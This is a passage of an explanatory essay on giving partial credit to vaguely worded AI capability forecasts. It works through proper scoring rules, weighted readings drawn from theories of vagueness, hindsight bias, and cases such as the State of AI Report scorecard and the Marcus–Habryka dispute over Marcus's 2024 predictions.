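# Assigning partial credit to loosely worded predictions about AI capability

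## What does partial credit for a prediction mean?

Partial credit is a score between 0 (wrong) and 1 (right) for a prediction that turned out neither plainly true nor plainly false. Meteorologists long ago developed a way to score forecasts that assign a probability to a specific event, and forecasting websites now use the same method. Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) seldom take that form. People tend to say that machines will never understand, will stay unreliable, or will soon overtake everyone, so anyone comparing their track records has to first decide what would have made those predictions true.

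Three published claims show the difficulty. At the start of 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Review of past predictions*, listed 25 forecasts for the year, and one that he held with high confidence was that "the lack of reliability will continue to haunt generative AI" (systems that produce text, images or code). Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, had a different expectation for the same year. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quoted his guess of AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". A more neutral forecast dates from 2018 and stands on the scorecard in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*: "Deep learning continues to dominate the discussion without major alternatives appearing." (Neutral is relative. The State of AI Report is an annual review of the field whose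 founding editor is prominent in AI investment.)

A reading of a prediction is a precise claim that a fair listener could take the speaker to mean, and grading becomes difficult when some readings are true and others are false. Generative AI made mistakes in 2025, so Marcus's prediction is true if "haunt" means any noticeable rate of error. It is much harder to say whether it is true if "haunt" means errors bad enough to stop firms from relying on the systems. Marcus treats Musk's guess as a failure, and he is right on a demanding reading of "smarter". But if "smarter" means recalling more facts than any person can, a grader could have marked the guess true before Musk made it. The State of AI team graded their own forecast about deep learning "partial" a year later and added that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

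### The parts of a prediction

A complete prediction includes an event, a threshold (how much of the event is enough), a date, a degree of confidence and a reason. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, because such statements constrain what someone who believes them should expect to see. Those constraints come from the event, threshold and date. None of the three claims has all of these in usable form.

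| Part | Marcus | Musk | State of AI Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Generative AI stays unreliable | An AI smarter than any one human | Deep learning dominates "the discussion" |
| Threshold | None for "haunt" | None for "smarter" | None for "dominate" or "major" |
| Date | End of 2025 | "Around" the end of 2025 | The following twelve months |
| Confidence | "High", no number | "Probably", no number | None |
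| Reason | None in the sentence | None in the sentence | None |

Some of the missing parts appear elsewhere. In the same essay, Marcus traces the weak spots of current systems to arguments in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* about composition (building new meanings out of known parts), factuality and reasoning. Musk's interview, if anything, makes his prediction less clear. Asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he took to mean AI smarter than the smartest human, he answered "probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE, 2024). The deadline could therefore be December 2025 or some point in 2026. The only causes he mentioned in that report, shortages of electricity and advanced chips, are reasons AGI might be delayed.

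Predictions can be loosely worded in several ways, which need to be handled differently. One is vagueness, the lack of a sharp threshold. A chatbot that gets one answer in five wrong has a reliability problem, and one that gets one in a million wrong does not, but the word "haunt" doesn't set a threshold between them, and more facts about chatbots wouldn't set one either. A grader has to choose a threshold or accept that the claim is true to a degree.

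A prediction is ambiguous when its words have several distinct meanings, each of which may be precise. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for users of the company's forecasting software, gives the example of whether Waymo, the driverless-taxi firm, will "expand to London". That could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. If Waymo has a permit but no passengers, a half point makes little sense, because the prediction is true under one meaning and false under another. The grader needs to find out which meaning the forecaster had in mind. Armstrong and colleagues had the same problem with a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, where only a careful reading of the original paper shows what counts as one.

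A prediction may also fail to specify which system it covers, with which tools and on which tasks. "Generative AI" covers everything from a free chatbot to an expensive model that can run code and check its own work. In 2025, the State of AI team forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake the US-dominated frontier on "a major leaderboard". They marked it a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on a ranking for web development, but noted that this was a lead on one task and not general supremacy. The hit was defensible because the forecast said "a major leaderboard"; without those words, the same event would have supported a much weaker verdict.

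### Two camps

Many of the disputed claims come from a long argument between symbolic critics and scaling boosters. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A symbolic critic holds that it will keep failing at reasoning, composition or reliability unless someone adds explicit symbol manipulation, which uses rules that operate on variables as algebra does. Marcus is the best-known critic of this kind. In an interview with Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, he argued that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". A scaling booster holds that more computing power, data and training of the current kind will soon produce human-level ability or better. Musk's guess is a booster's claim.

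Boosters and sceptics can describe the same development in opposite terms. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, pointed to test-time compute (giving a model extra time to reason before it answers) as the next big thing. A sceptical commentary in Fortune (2025) grants that this is a new thing to scale, but attributes the interest in it to the shrinking returns from scaling compute and data alone. A booster can reply that scaling moved to a new quantity. Whether scaling ran out depends on whether "scaling" in the original prediction covered test-time compute, so a grader has to resolve that ambiguity before judging the prediction.

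### Resolution criteria and the clarity test

Resolution criteria are the written conditions under which a prediction counts as true or false. Forecasters who want a usable score write them in advance. Decision analysts, who advise on choices under uncertainty, use the clarity test to check whether such conditions are good enough. Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, recommends the test to make sure that people know what they are talking about.

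The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who has read every future newspaper and every instrument but has no judgement of her own. A prediction passes if she can say straight away whether the event occurred, and fails if she has to ask what the speaker meant. She must lack judgement because otherwise she could decide for herself that the errors of 2025 were bad enough to count as haunting, and vague predictions would pass.

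The State of AI scorecard includes both very precise and very vague forecasts. In 2021 State of AI predicted that the market value of ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, would reach $500 billion within the year. The clairvoyant could settle this by checking ASML's market value, which was about $165 billion on 3 October 2022, so the forecast was a miss. One of the nine open forecasts in the 2026 edition reads, in full, "AGI 2027", which the clairvoyant could not settle. Nor could she settle any of the three claims above without asking what "smarter" and "haunt" mean, or whose discussion deep learning was supposed to dominate.

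Partial credit is an attempt to score predictions about questions that are hard to check, such as whether AI systems have become reliable, while acknowledging that the scoring is less clear-cut than it is for easily checked questions. Reliability is what most readers care about, and a figure that is easy to look up, such as ASML's share price, is a poor measure of what AI can do.

### Scores for forecasts with numbers

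Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) point out in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* that the usual accuracy measures require a numerical probability and an event defined clearly enough to tell whether it happened. A prediction that has both can be scored with a short calculation.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

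(p − y)²

A forecaster's score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. The same 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Some statisticians flip the sign and treat the log score as a penalty. The two rules differ most when forecasts are extremely confident. Changing a wrong forecast from 80% to 99% raises the Brier score from 0.64 to 0.98 and lowers the log score from −1.61 to −4.61. At 100%, the log score for a wrong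 forecast is minus infinity.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other answer does as well, and the Brier and log scores both meet that standard. For the Brier score one can check this by hand. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and announces p. The expected score is

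q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the announced probability, and the first is smallest when p = q. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 when announcing 70% and a worse score of 0.30 when announcing 100%.

Scoring by the plain gap between p and y, without the square, rewards overclaiming, even though the rule looks just as sensible. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.42, but can improve it to 0.30 by claiming 100%. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by "hedging" or "playing the system". In his worked example, ten forecasts of rain score 0.19, while giving a 30% chance every time, which matches how often it rained, scores 0.42. Brier added the squared gaps for rain and for no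 rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice what the formula above would give.

Some public forecasting sites use proper scores. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. They also warn that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data is collected. Gneiting and Raftery add that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered exactly the same questions, so the scores of AI critics and boosters can't be compared directly if they answered different ones.

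### Half a point for a partial

Most public predictions about AI have no probability attached, and the simplest grading scheme in use doesn't require one. Each year the State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades each as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line justification. Each prediction is meant to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The report defines a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, because the event was the wrong size, the trend came from a different actor than predicted, or the figure came close to the threshold without crossing it. It gives one success rate that counts only hits and another that also counts each partial as half a hit.

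Through the 2026 edition, they had graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The strict rate is 33/69, or 48%. With half credit for partials, it is (33 + 6.5)/69, or 57%. The nine-point gap is fairly small, but the gap can be much larger in a single year. The ten forecasts from 2025 produced 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses, for a strict rate of 20% and a half-credit rate of 45%.

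The weight given to a partial can change which year looks worst. The eight forecasts from 2018 produced 3 hits and 1 partial, which scores 38% on a strict count and 44% with half credit. 2025 was far worse than 2018 on the strict count but slightly better with half credit. The order flips when a partial is worth about 0.47 of a hit, only slightly less than the half point the scheme uses.

The five partials from 2025 also differ from one another. One forecast was that President Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and the Supreme Court would strike it down. He issued the order, but the Court did not strike it down. Another was that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery. Several groups reported discoveries, but people disagreed about their significance, so the partial credit reflects the vagueness of "meaningful". A third was that local opposition to data centres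 would sway elections in 2026. As the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains, the opposition became a major campaign issue, but the grades came out before the November vote. That half point means the outcome was unknown, and a later grader could change it to a hit or leave it as it is.

The writers grade their own work and advise readers to treat partial grades with suspicion. Some of the hits deserve suspicion too. In 2021 they predicted that small image-recognition models would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They counted this as a hit, although the model they cite missed both conditions, reaching 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. They also promise never to edit a prediction after publication, yet according to their scorecard, they broadened a forecast about AI chip companies to "acquires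 or builds" in the 2024 edition and counted it as a hit.

The State of AI team say their misses have in common "Timing, more than direction." In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. That didn't happen, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Their 2023 prediction of a training run costing more than $1 billion missed its deadline, and they say events then overtook it. They give examples but no count, so the finding is suggestive at best. As a rough check, the scorecard's reasons for 8 of the 23 misses contain the word "yet". This is consistent with many of the predicted events being late, but it shows only that the graders expected them to happen eventually. The team also admit to other kinds of error, such as predicting that investment in humanoid robots would trail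 off in a year when it roughly doubled.

They still defend the one-year deadline, arguing that it should be possible for a forecast to be wrong about timing. That seems right for a forecast of dates. But the prediction of a $1 billion training run then scores zero for missing the deadline, the same as if the run had never happened, while a forecast that got half of its conditions right by the deadline scores 0.5.

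Confidence doesn't affect the half point either. Marcus sorts his forecasts into high, medium and low confidence, but under this scheme a half-true high-confidence forecast would earn the same as a half-true low-confidence one. He says that his prediction of 2024 as a year of AI disillusionment "perhaps deserve[s] partial credit", without saying how much. The half point also doesn't depend on difficulty. The State of AI team point out that most of their calls were unlikely events, but their percentages don't account for baseline probability (how likely informed people thought the outcome beforehand). For the editions up to 2024, they scored 75% on industry forecasts and 38% on geopolitics. The lower geopolitics score may reflect harder questions as much as worse judgement, and it rests on only four forecasts.

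Partial credit for a forecast also doesn't extend to the reason behind it. Generative AI might stay unreliable because neural networks lack explicit symbols, as Marcus believes, or because companies release products before they finish testing them. Those explanations imply very different things about the next generation of systems, and a grader who awards half a point for "haunt" has not chosen between them.

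## How can a vague claim be given a test after the event?

Graders usually award a half point by feel, which leaves nothing for anyone else to check. A more open method is to list the reasonable interpretations of the prediction, give each one a weight, and check them one at a time. The score is the weighted share of interpretations that came true. Someone who disagrees can then say which weight or verdict they would change.

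1. Recover what the speaker meant. Collect what they said and wrote at the time, above all their own examples. When Marcus predicted that AI agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases", he gave a better guide to his idea of reliability than any dictionary could. Explanations from after the event count for less.
2. List the fair readings, judged by what an informed listener knew at the time. Each needs an event, a threshold and a date.
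3. Give each reading a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Do this before looking at outcomes.
4. Grade each reading 1 or 0. If no available evidence could settle it, mark it unscored.
5. Report the weighted share that came true, the lowest and highest scores that other reasonable weights would give, and the unscored share.

Asking the speaker what they meant helps more with ambiguity than with vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that a speaker can declare that by "child" she meant a young person and not somebody's offspring, but she can't make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Similarly, Musk could say whether "smarter" referred to scientific reasoning or to general knowledge, but he couldn't make it mean a score of 90% on some exam after the fact.

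Sometimes the speaker never had one meaning in mind. The philosopher Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, asks whether "heavier than" meant greater mass or greater weight to people before Newton, who didn't distinguish them. Both readings are fair, so a grader has to keep both.

### Why the weights come first

A grader who knows what happened may think the reading that came true was the obvious one. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of the 1814 fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who read only the account put a British victory at about 34%, while those who also read that the British had won put it at about 57%. Other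 groups read that a different outcome had occurred, and they rated that outcome as more likely. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the bias remained.

People also misremember their own forecasts. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible events before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The effect is usually modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations.

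This research mostly measured probabilities, not interpretations of words. Knowing the outcome probably also distorts how a grader interprets a claim, especially when the grader has taken a side, but that is an inference.

The best safeguard is to have people who don't know the outcome write the readings and weights. This is fairly easy for a forecast about an obscure benchmark, but nearly impossible for one about whether chatbots still make mistakes, because everyone knows the outcome. In that case, a grader can remove the speaker's name, ask people from both camps for weights, and publish those weights before collecting any figures. Records from the time, such as betting odds, are also useful because nobody can revise them later.

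It also helps if the grader has nothing to gain. The creator of *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a prediction market on some of Marcus's longer-range forecasts, calls Marcus's grading of his own 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable". The creator plans to grade by general consensus and has promised not to bet. That removes a financial motive, but a consensus that forms after the event can also be affected by hindsight bias.

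### Degrees of truth

The weighted share comes from supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that starts from the idea that a vague sentence can be made precise in several ways, called precisifications. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine argued that a vague sentence is true only if it is true on every admissible precisification, and is neither true nor false if it is true on some and false on others.

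On that view most of the disputed forecasts about AI are neither true nor false, which doesn't help anyone who wants a score. Hans Kamp proposed a finer measure in the same year. As Kennedy (2006), in *Partial Models, Supervaluation and Degrees of Truth*, summarises it, a sentence's degree of truth is the probability of the precisifications on which it comes out true. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, give a general version. With a weight w for each precisification, and t equal to 1 if the sentence is true on it and 0 otherwise,

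degree of truth = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ

They let some precisifications be more admissible than others, so a strained reading can count for less than a natural one.

Degrees of truth defined in this way behave like probabilities, so the scores for a claim and its exact denial must add up to 1. If a critic earns 0.8 for "unreliable", a booster who said the opposite gets 0.2. The grader also has to use the same readings of "reliable" for both claims, without being stricter with one than the other.

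A grader should check a two-part forecast as a whole on each precise reading, rather than combine the scores for its parts. Some rivals to the weighted-share account give a conjunction the lower of its parts' values. Iacona and Iaquinto use an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, of a man drifting off to sleep. At some point "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are each half true, so the rival rule makes "he is awake and he is asleep" half true as well. The weighted-share account gives it 0, because no precise reading makes both parts true.

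The main objection is that the weights are arbitrary. Marra (2013), in *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness*, asks what could make a coat red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, mostly uses a simple count, in which a sentence true on 90% of its sharpenings is 0.9 determinate. He suggests that weights could instead reflect how well each sharpening fits the facts that fix meaning, but concedes that building such a measure is likely to be controversial.

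Simply counting readings isn't neutral either, because a grader who splits one reading into two near-copies doubles its weight. Kamp saw a related difficulty with words that cover several abilities. If Smith is much better at mathematics and Jones is more quick-witted, the probabilities assigned to different readings of "clever" could make "Smith is cleverer" true merely because the gap in mathematics is larger. "Smarter than any human" has the same problem across many more abilities.

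Iacona and Iaquinto also offer a more modest interpretation, in which the number measures how far it is rational to accept the sentence, given reasonable beliefs about what its words mean. This suits graders, because their weights are estimates of what somebody meant. The interpretation explains what kind of number the score is, but it doesn't determine which number is right.

A grader can show how much the weights matter by supposing that each could reasonably be half or double the chosen value, before rescaling the total to 1. If the readings that came true have a combined weight of S, the lowest possible score is S/(4 − 3S) and the highest is 4S/(1 + 3S). A score of 0.5 could then be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, while 0.9 could be anything from 0.69 to 0.97. If every reading came true, the score is 1 whatever the weights are. The factor of two is a convention, but the ranges show that a middling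 score depends heavily on the grader's choice of weights and that a second decimal place means very little.

### "Large language models will remain unreliable"

Suppose someone made this claim in January 2025, and a grader checks it against evidence from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. The speaker can't have had a standard definition of reliability in mind, because there wasn't one. In 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan still found in *New Paper* that the AI industry had neither a good definition of reliability nor good tools for measuring it.

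*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers some possible readings of the word "reliable". It borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and divides reliability into consistency (the same result each time), robustness (coping with small changes and faults), predictability (knowing when an agent is likely to fail) and safety (limited harm when it does). The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

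These measures are designed to be independent of accuracy. The score for consistent outcomes, for example, is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task gets 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.64, and one that always fails gets a perfect 1. Few critics would call that last agent reliable, so a grader also needs a separate measure of how often the systems fail.

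Four readings seem fair. The weights are illustrative, with the most on plain failure because that is how most listeners would take the word.

| Reading | Threshold | Weight | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent failure | Leading systems fail at least one multi-step task in ten | 0.40 | 1 |
| No warning | Stated confidence says little about which tasks will fail | 0.25 | 1 |
| Short jobs only | Cannot do an hour of skilled work four times in five | 0.20 | 1 |
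| Brittleness | Loses over a tenth of its accuracy after small changes or faults | 0.15 | 0 |

There is clear evidence of frequent failure. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, which draws on Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that top models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored between 62.9% and 70.2% on τ-bench. This benchmark tests agents that talk to customers and use software tools. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, reports accuracies of 62.8% and 79.5% on its two benchmarks.

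"No warning" can be tested with Princeton's predictability score, which is 1 minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 and 0.84 on two benchmarks. A model that stated its average success rate before every task, with no idea which tasks were hard, would score about 0.77 and 0.84. GPT-5.5's confidence therefore added a little information on one benchmark and almost none on the other. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* also reports that the model led important benchmarks but had trouble telling what it knew from what it didn't.

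The grade for "short jobs only" depends on the success rate that the grader demands. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to models. It then estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a given success rate. In late 2025 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The 50% estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. A one-hour task was well within the model's range at 50% success but beyond it at 80%. Most people would call an assistant that fails half the time unreliable, which favours the 80% figure. The grade may not have lasted long, because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours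 or more.

Symbolic critics have long complained that AI is brittle, but the evidence here goes against them. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions, reordered data and made tools fail, then compared accuracy with and without the changes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 and 0.97 for robustness, meaning it kept nearly all of its accuracy. The researchers tested everyday disturbances and excluded deliberate attacks, and a critic who meant that AI fails on completely unfamiliar problems could fairly object to the test.

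The weighted share is 0.85, with a range from 0.59 to 0.96. Using the 50% horizon for "short jobs only" would lower the share to 0.65. The claim scored well either way, largely because its most natural meaning was also the easiest to satisfy.

A grader should leave out readings of a claim that would be true of any system. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Language models are obviously unreliable by that standard, but a listener in 2025 wouldn't have thought that someone calling them unreliable had that standard in mind. A forecaster can also make a claim testable in advance. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* reviews a forecast that AI assistants for web browsers would still need human supervision after 30 seconds. That threshold made it much easier to mark the forecast correct.

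### "Will never truly understand"

This claim is harder, because some of what people mean by it has no known test. (The word "never" is a separate problem, since no finite wait can confirm it. A grader can still ask whether the claim held as of autumn 2026.)

The claim can fairly be read in at least three ways, as being about what the systems do, what goes on inside them or whether they experience anything. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* summarises Marcus's argument that GPT must lack a skill called world-modelling because it makes ridiculous mistakes that no human would make. He argues that even a system with enough data to answer every reasoning problem would be using something like a giant lookup table, so a perfect test score wouldn't satisfy someone who holds this view. A grader therefore can't stop at behaviour, and might give behaviour and internal models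 a weight of 0.4 each and experience 0.2.

Researchers can test the reading about internal models by looking inside a network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside it, and altering that representation changed the model's predictions about legal moves. But a model can also do well without a coherent representation of its subject. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a model on taxi routes in New York. It was very good at giving directions, but the street map they reconstructed from it included impossible streets, and detours made it fail much more often.

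The critic's claim is therefore false if "understanding" requires some internal model and true so far if it requires a coherent one. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so either grade could change for larger systems. The Astral Codex Ten essay adds that people have world-models only in a loose sense, as messy habits of thought that approximate the formal idea when they work well. If that is right, it would be unfair to require more coherence than people have. Splitting the weight evenly gives 0.2 for a true reading and 0.2 for a false one.

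There is no accepted test for whether a language model has inner experience, so that 0.2 remains unscored. Giving it half credit would reward claims for being untestable. A critic who said only that machines will never have inner experience would get 0.5 forever, while a critic who made a testable claim and was wrong would get 0. Half credit would also make an untested claim look the same as one the grader had checked and found half right, because one of two equally weighted readings came true and the other did not.

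Philosophers have a similar disagreement about indeterminate statements. Williams explores the view that someone should be 50% confident in a typical borderline case. He contrasts this with Field's position that someone who thinks a statement is indeterminate should reject both it and its denial. Leaving experience unscored is closer to Field's position, but for a different reason, which is that the question may have a definite answer that nobody can yet find.

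Graders can also give up too soon on finding a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the question of where a snake's tail begins, which can be answered by finding the end of the rib cage, even though it sounds unanswerable. An unscored reading should stay on the list in case someone devises a test for it.

### When the test decides the verdict

The remaining reading, about behaviour, could be tested with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. A grader could say that a system understands in this sense if it solves at least 95% of them.

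On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score came from a different harness, which is the software that presents a test to a model and handles its replies. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company and which the foundation uses for comparisons. It scored 99.9% with a harness that has features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

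With the Standard harness, the critic's claim is true on readings with a total weight of 0.6, false on readings with a total weight of 0.2, and untestable on the rest. With OpenAI's features, the true and false weights swap. The score, which is the true weight divided by the testable weight, falls from 0.75 to 0.25, although the model and the date are the same.

The choice of harness should depend on what the speaker said. Someone who claimed that neural networks can't understand on their own has a good case for the Standard harness. But if the claim was that no machine would ever do such things, the speaker can't exclude a machine for having better software around it. If the wording doesn't settle which harness to use, each belongs to a separate reading of the claim, with its own weight.

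A test can also become unreliable before grading is finished. Many forecasters used SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether models can fix real software faults. Agents' performance on it rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to VentureBeat's account of the AI Index. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026, while people were still grading forecasts that depended on it. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

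If a forecast named a score on SWE-bench Verified, the grader can still look up the answer. A forecast about programming ability that the grader had planned to check with SWE-bench needs a different test. The grader should choose that test before looking at its scores, for the same reason that the grader sets the weights first. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns more broadly that AI progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it.

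### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

Gary Marcus summarised his forecasts for 2024 in a tweet that March. At the end of the year he judged that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3 model, which had been announced in December but not released. In 2025 he claimed a score of 7 out of 7 and asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about reasoning and AI, for a critique.

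Habryka inverted each prediction and asked whether the original or the inverted version matched the year's events better. He then gave each prediction a grade between 0 and 1.

| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's inversion | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | Fewer than 7 or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
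| Price wars | Little need for frequent price cuts | 1 |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over rivals) | Leaders can earn large sums without worrying about rivals | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | None given | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost none, or among the fastest in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Very low or very high returns, shared by very few or very many | 0.1 |

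The total is 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought that 4 was arguable and that 5 would be seriously stretching things.

Inverting a prediction helps guard against a common grading mistake, accepting the prediction because something in it sounds right. But this works only if the inversion exactly denies the original. Habryka set "modest" adoption against two extremes, which left out a year of brisk but unremarkable growth. His inversion of "very little moat" was also extreme, which probably helped Marcus. He changed his inversion of "no massive advance" after someone pointed out that it should simply be "there was a massive advance". Inversion also doesn't determine how much partial credit to give. Habryka chose 0.35 for one prediction because it seemed more false than right but "was pointing at something real".

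Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable". The score of 0 for the second prediction annoyed him most. He said practically everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent, that he had explicitly offered its absence as a yardstick, and that it had not appeared.

One commenter sided with Marcus on almost every item, pointing out that there had been no GPT-5 and that the benefits of scale seemed to have slowed after GPT-4. Habryka replied that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, seemed a bigger deal than GPT-5. Another commenter noted that GPT-5 appeared only in brackets after the main claim, so a different massive advance could make the prediction false. A third leaned towards that view, because a forecast shouldn't depend on what OpenAI calls its products, but also thought half credit was reasonable. Someone else suggested a score between 0 and 0.2, and Habryka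 agreed that 0.2 would be fine.

Weighting the possible readings would give this prediction partial credit. It is true if it meant that no successful GPT-5 would appear, or that larger training runs would not produce another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It is false if it covered any major advance and reasoning models count as one. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 on these readings, the score is 0.6, with a range from 0.27 to 0.86. That would raise Marcus's total to 3.85. The width of the range matters more than the extra 0.6, because the wording doesn't justify either Marcus's full point or Habryka's 0.

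The other disagreements were partly about facts and partly about wording. Habryka counted more than 20 models at GPT-4 level, from over ten companies, using the computing power behind each model as a rough guide. Marcus answered that there had been only about two when he made the forecast and that people had found his number surprisingly high. lhl, who checked the same list separately, marked the prediction broadly right. A commenter observed that "7 or more" would have been correct, but Marcus's "7–10" set an upper limit that turned out to be wrong.

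Habryka read "modest lasting adoption" as adoption that would be both modest and lasting, and he judged that companies were taking up AI extraordinarily fast. Marcus said that trying something out isn't adopting it. Several commenters agreed with that distinction, and Habryka conceded that "lasting" is very hard to judge after a single year. A grader could have left that part of the prediction unscored.

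Habryka counted Nvidia's profits, although Nvidia sells chips to the AI companies, and Marcus accused him of inventing his own definition. A commenter who disagreed with Marcus elsewhere sided with him on this. But even excluding chip makers, the prediction doesn't fully hold, because Marcus himself said most of the companies had lost money, which is hard to describe as profits split 7–10 ways.

Old betting odds settled a question about GPT-5 that people could not settle from memory. Habryka doubted that anyone in late 2023 had expected GPT-5 within a few months, and the odds of a 2023 release had indeed fallen to between 2% and 7% by the last three months of that year. But in January 2024 bettors gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would appear before 2025. Marcus was therefore wrong if "imminent" meant weeks away, but right that he had gone against the prevailing view for 2024.

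Marcus offered to respond in more detail to a balanced review of his predictions going back to 1998. One commenter proposed that he and someone from Habryka's circle work together to write predictions for mid-2026 and settle any ambiguities before the results came in.

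## How is stated confidence turned into a number?

Habryka's grades didn't reflect how sure Marcus had sounded. Counting confidence requires a number, even when the forecaster gave only words. Suppose one writer says that AI agents will handle most customer-service calls by the end of next year, and another says that they could well do so. The first commits more strongly, so she should gain more if it happens and lose more if it doesn't. If both got the same mark, people could overclaim without penalty. If "will" means 0.9 and "could well" means 0.6, the first writer's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 if the prediction comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't, while the second's is 0.16 or 0.36.

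The quickest way to get such numbers is to look them up. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), for example, uses average meanings for 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", which Vogel and colleagues compiled in 2022. But the averages don't show how much people disagree about what these expressions mean.

### What people take the words to mean

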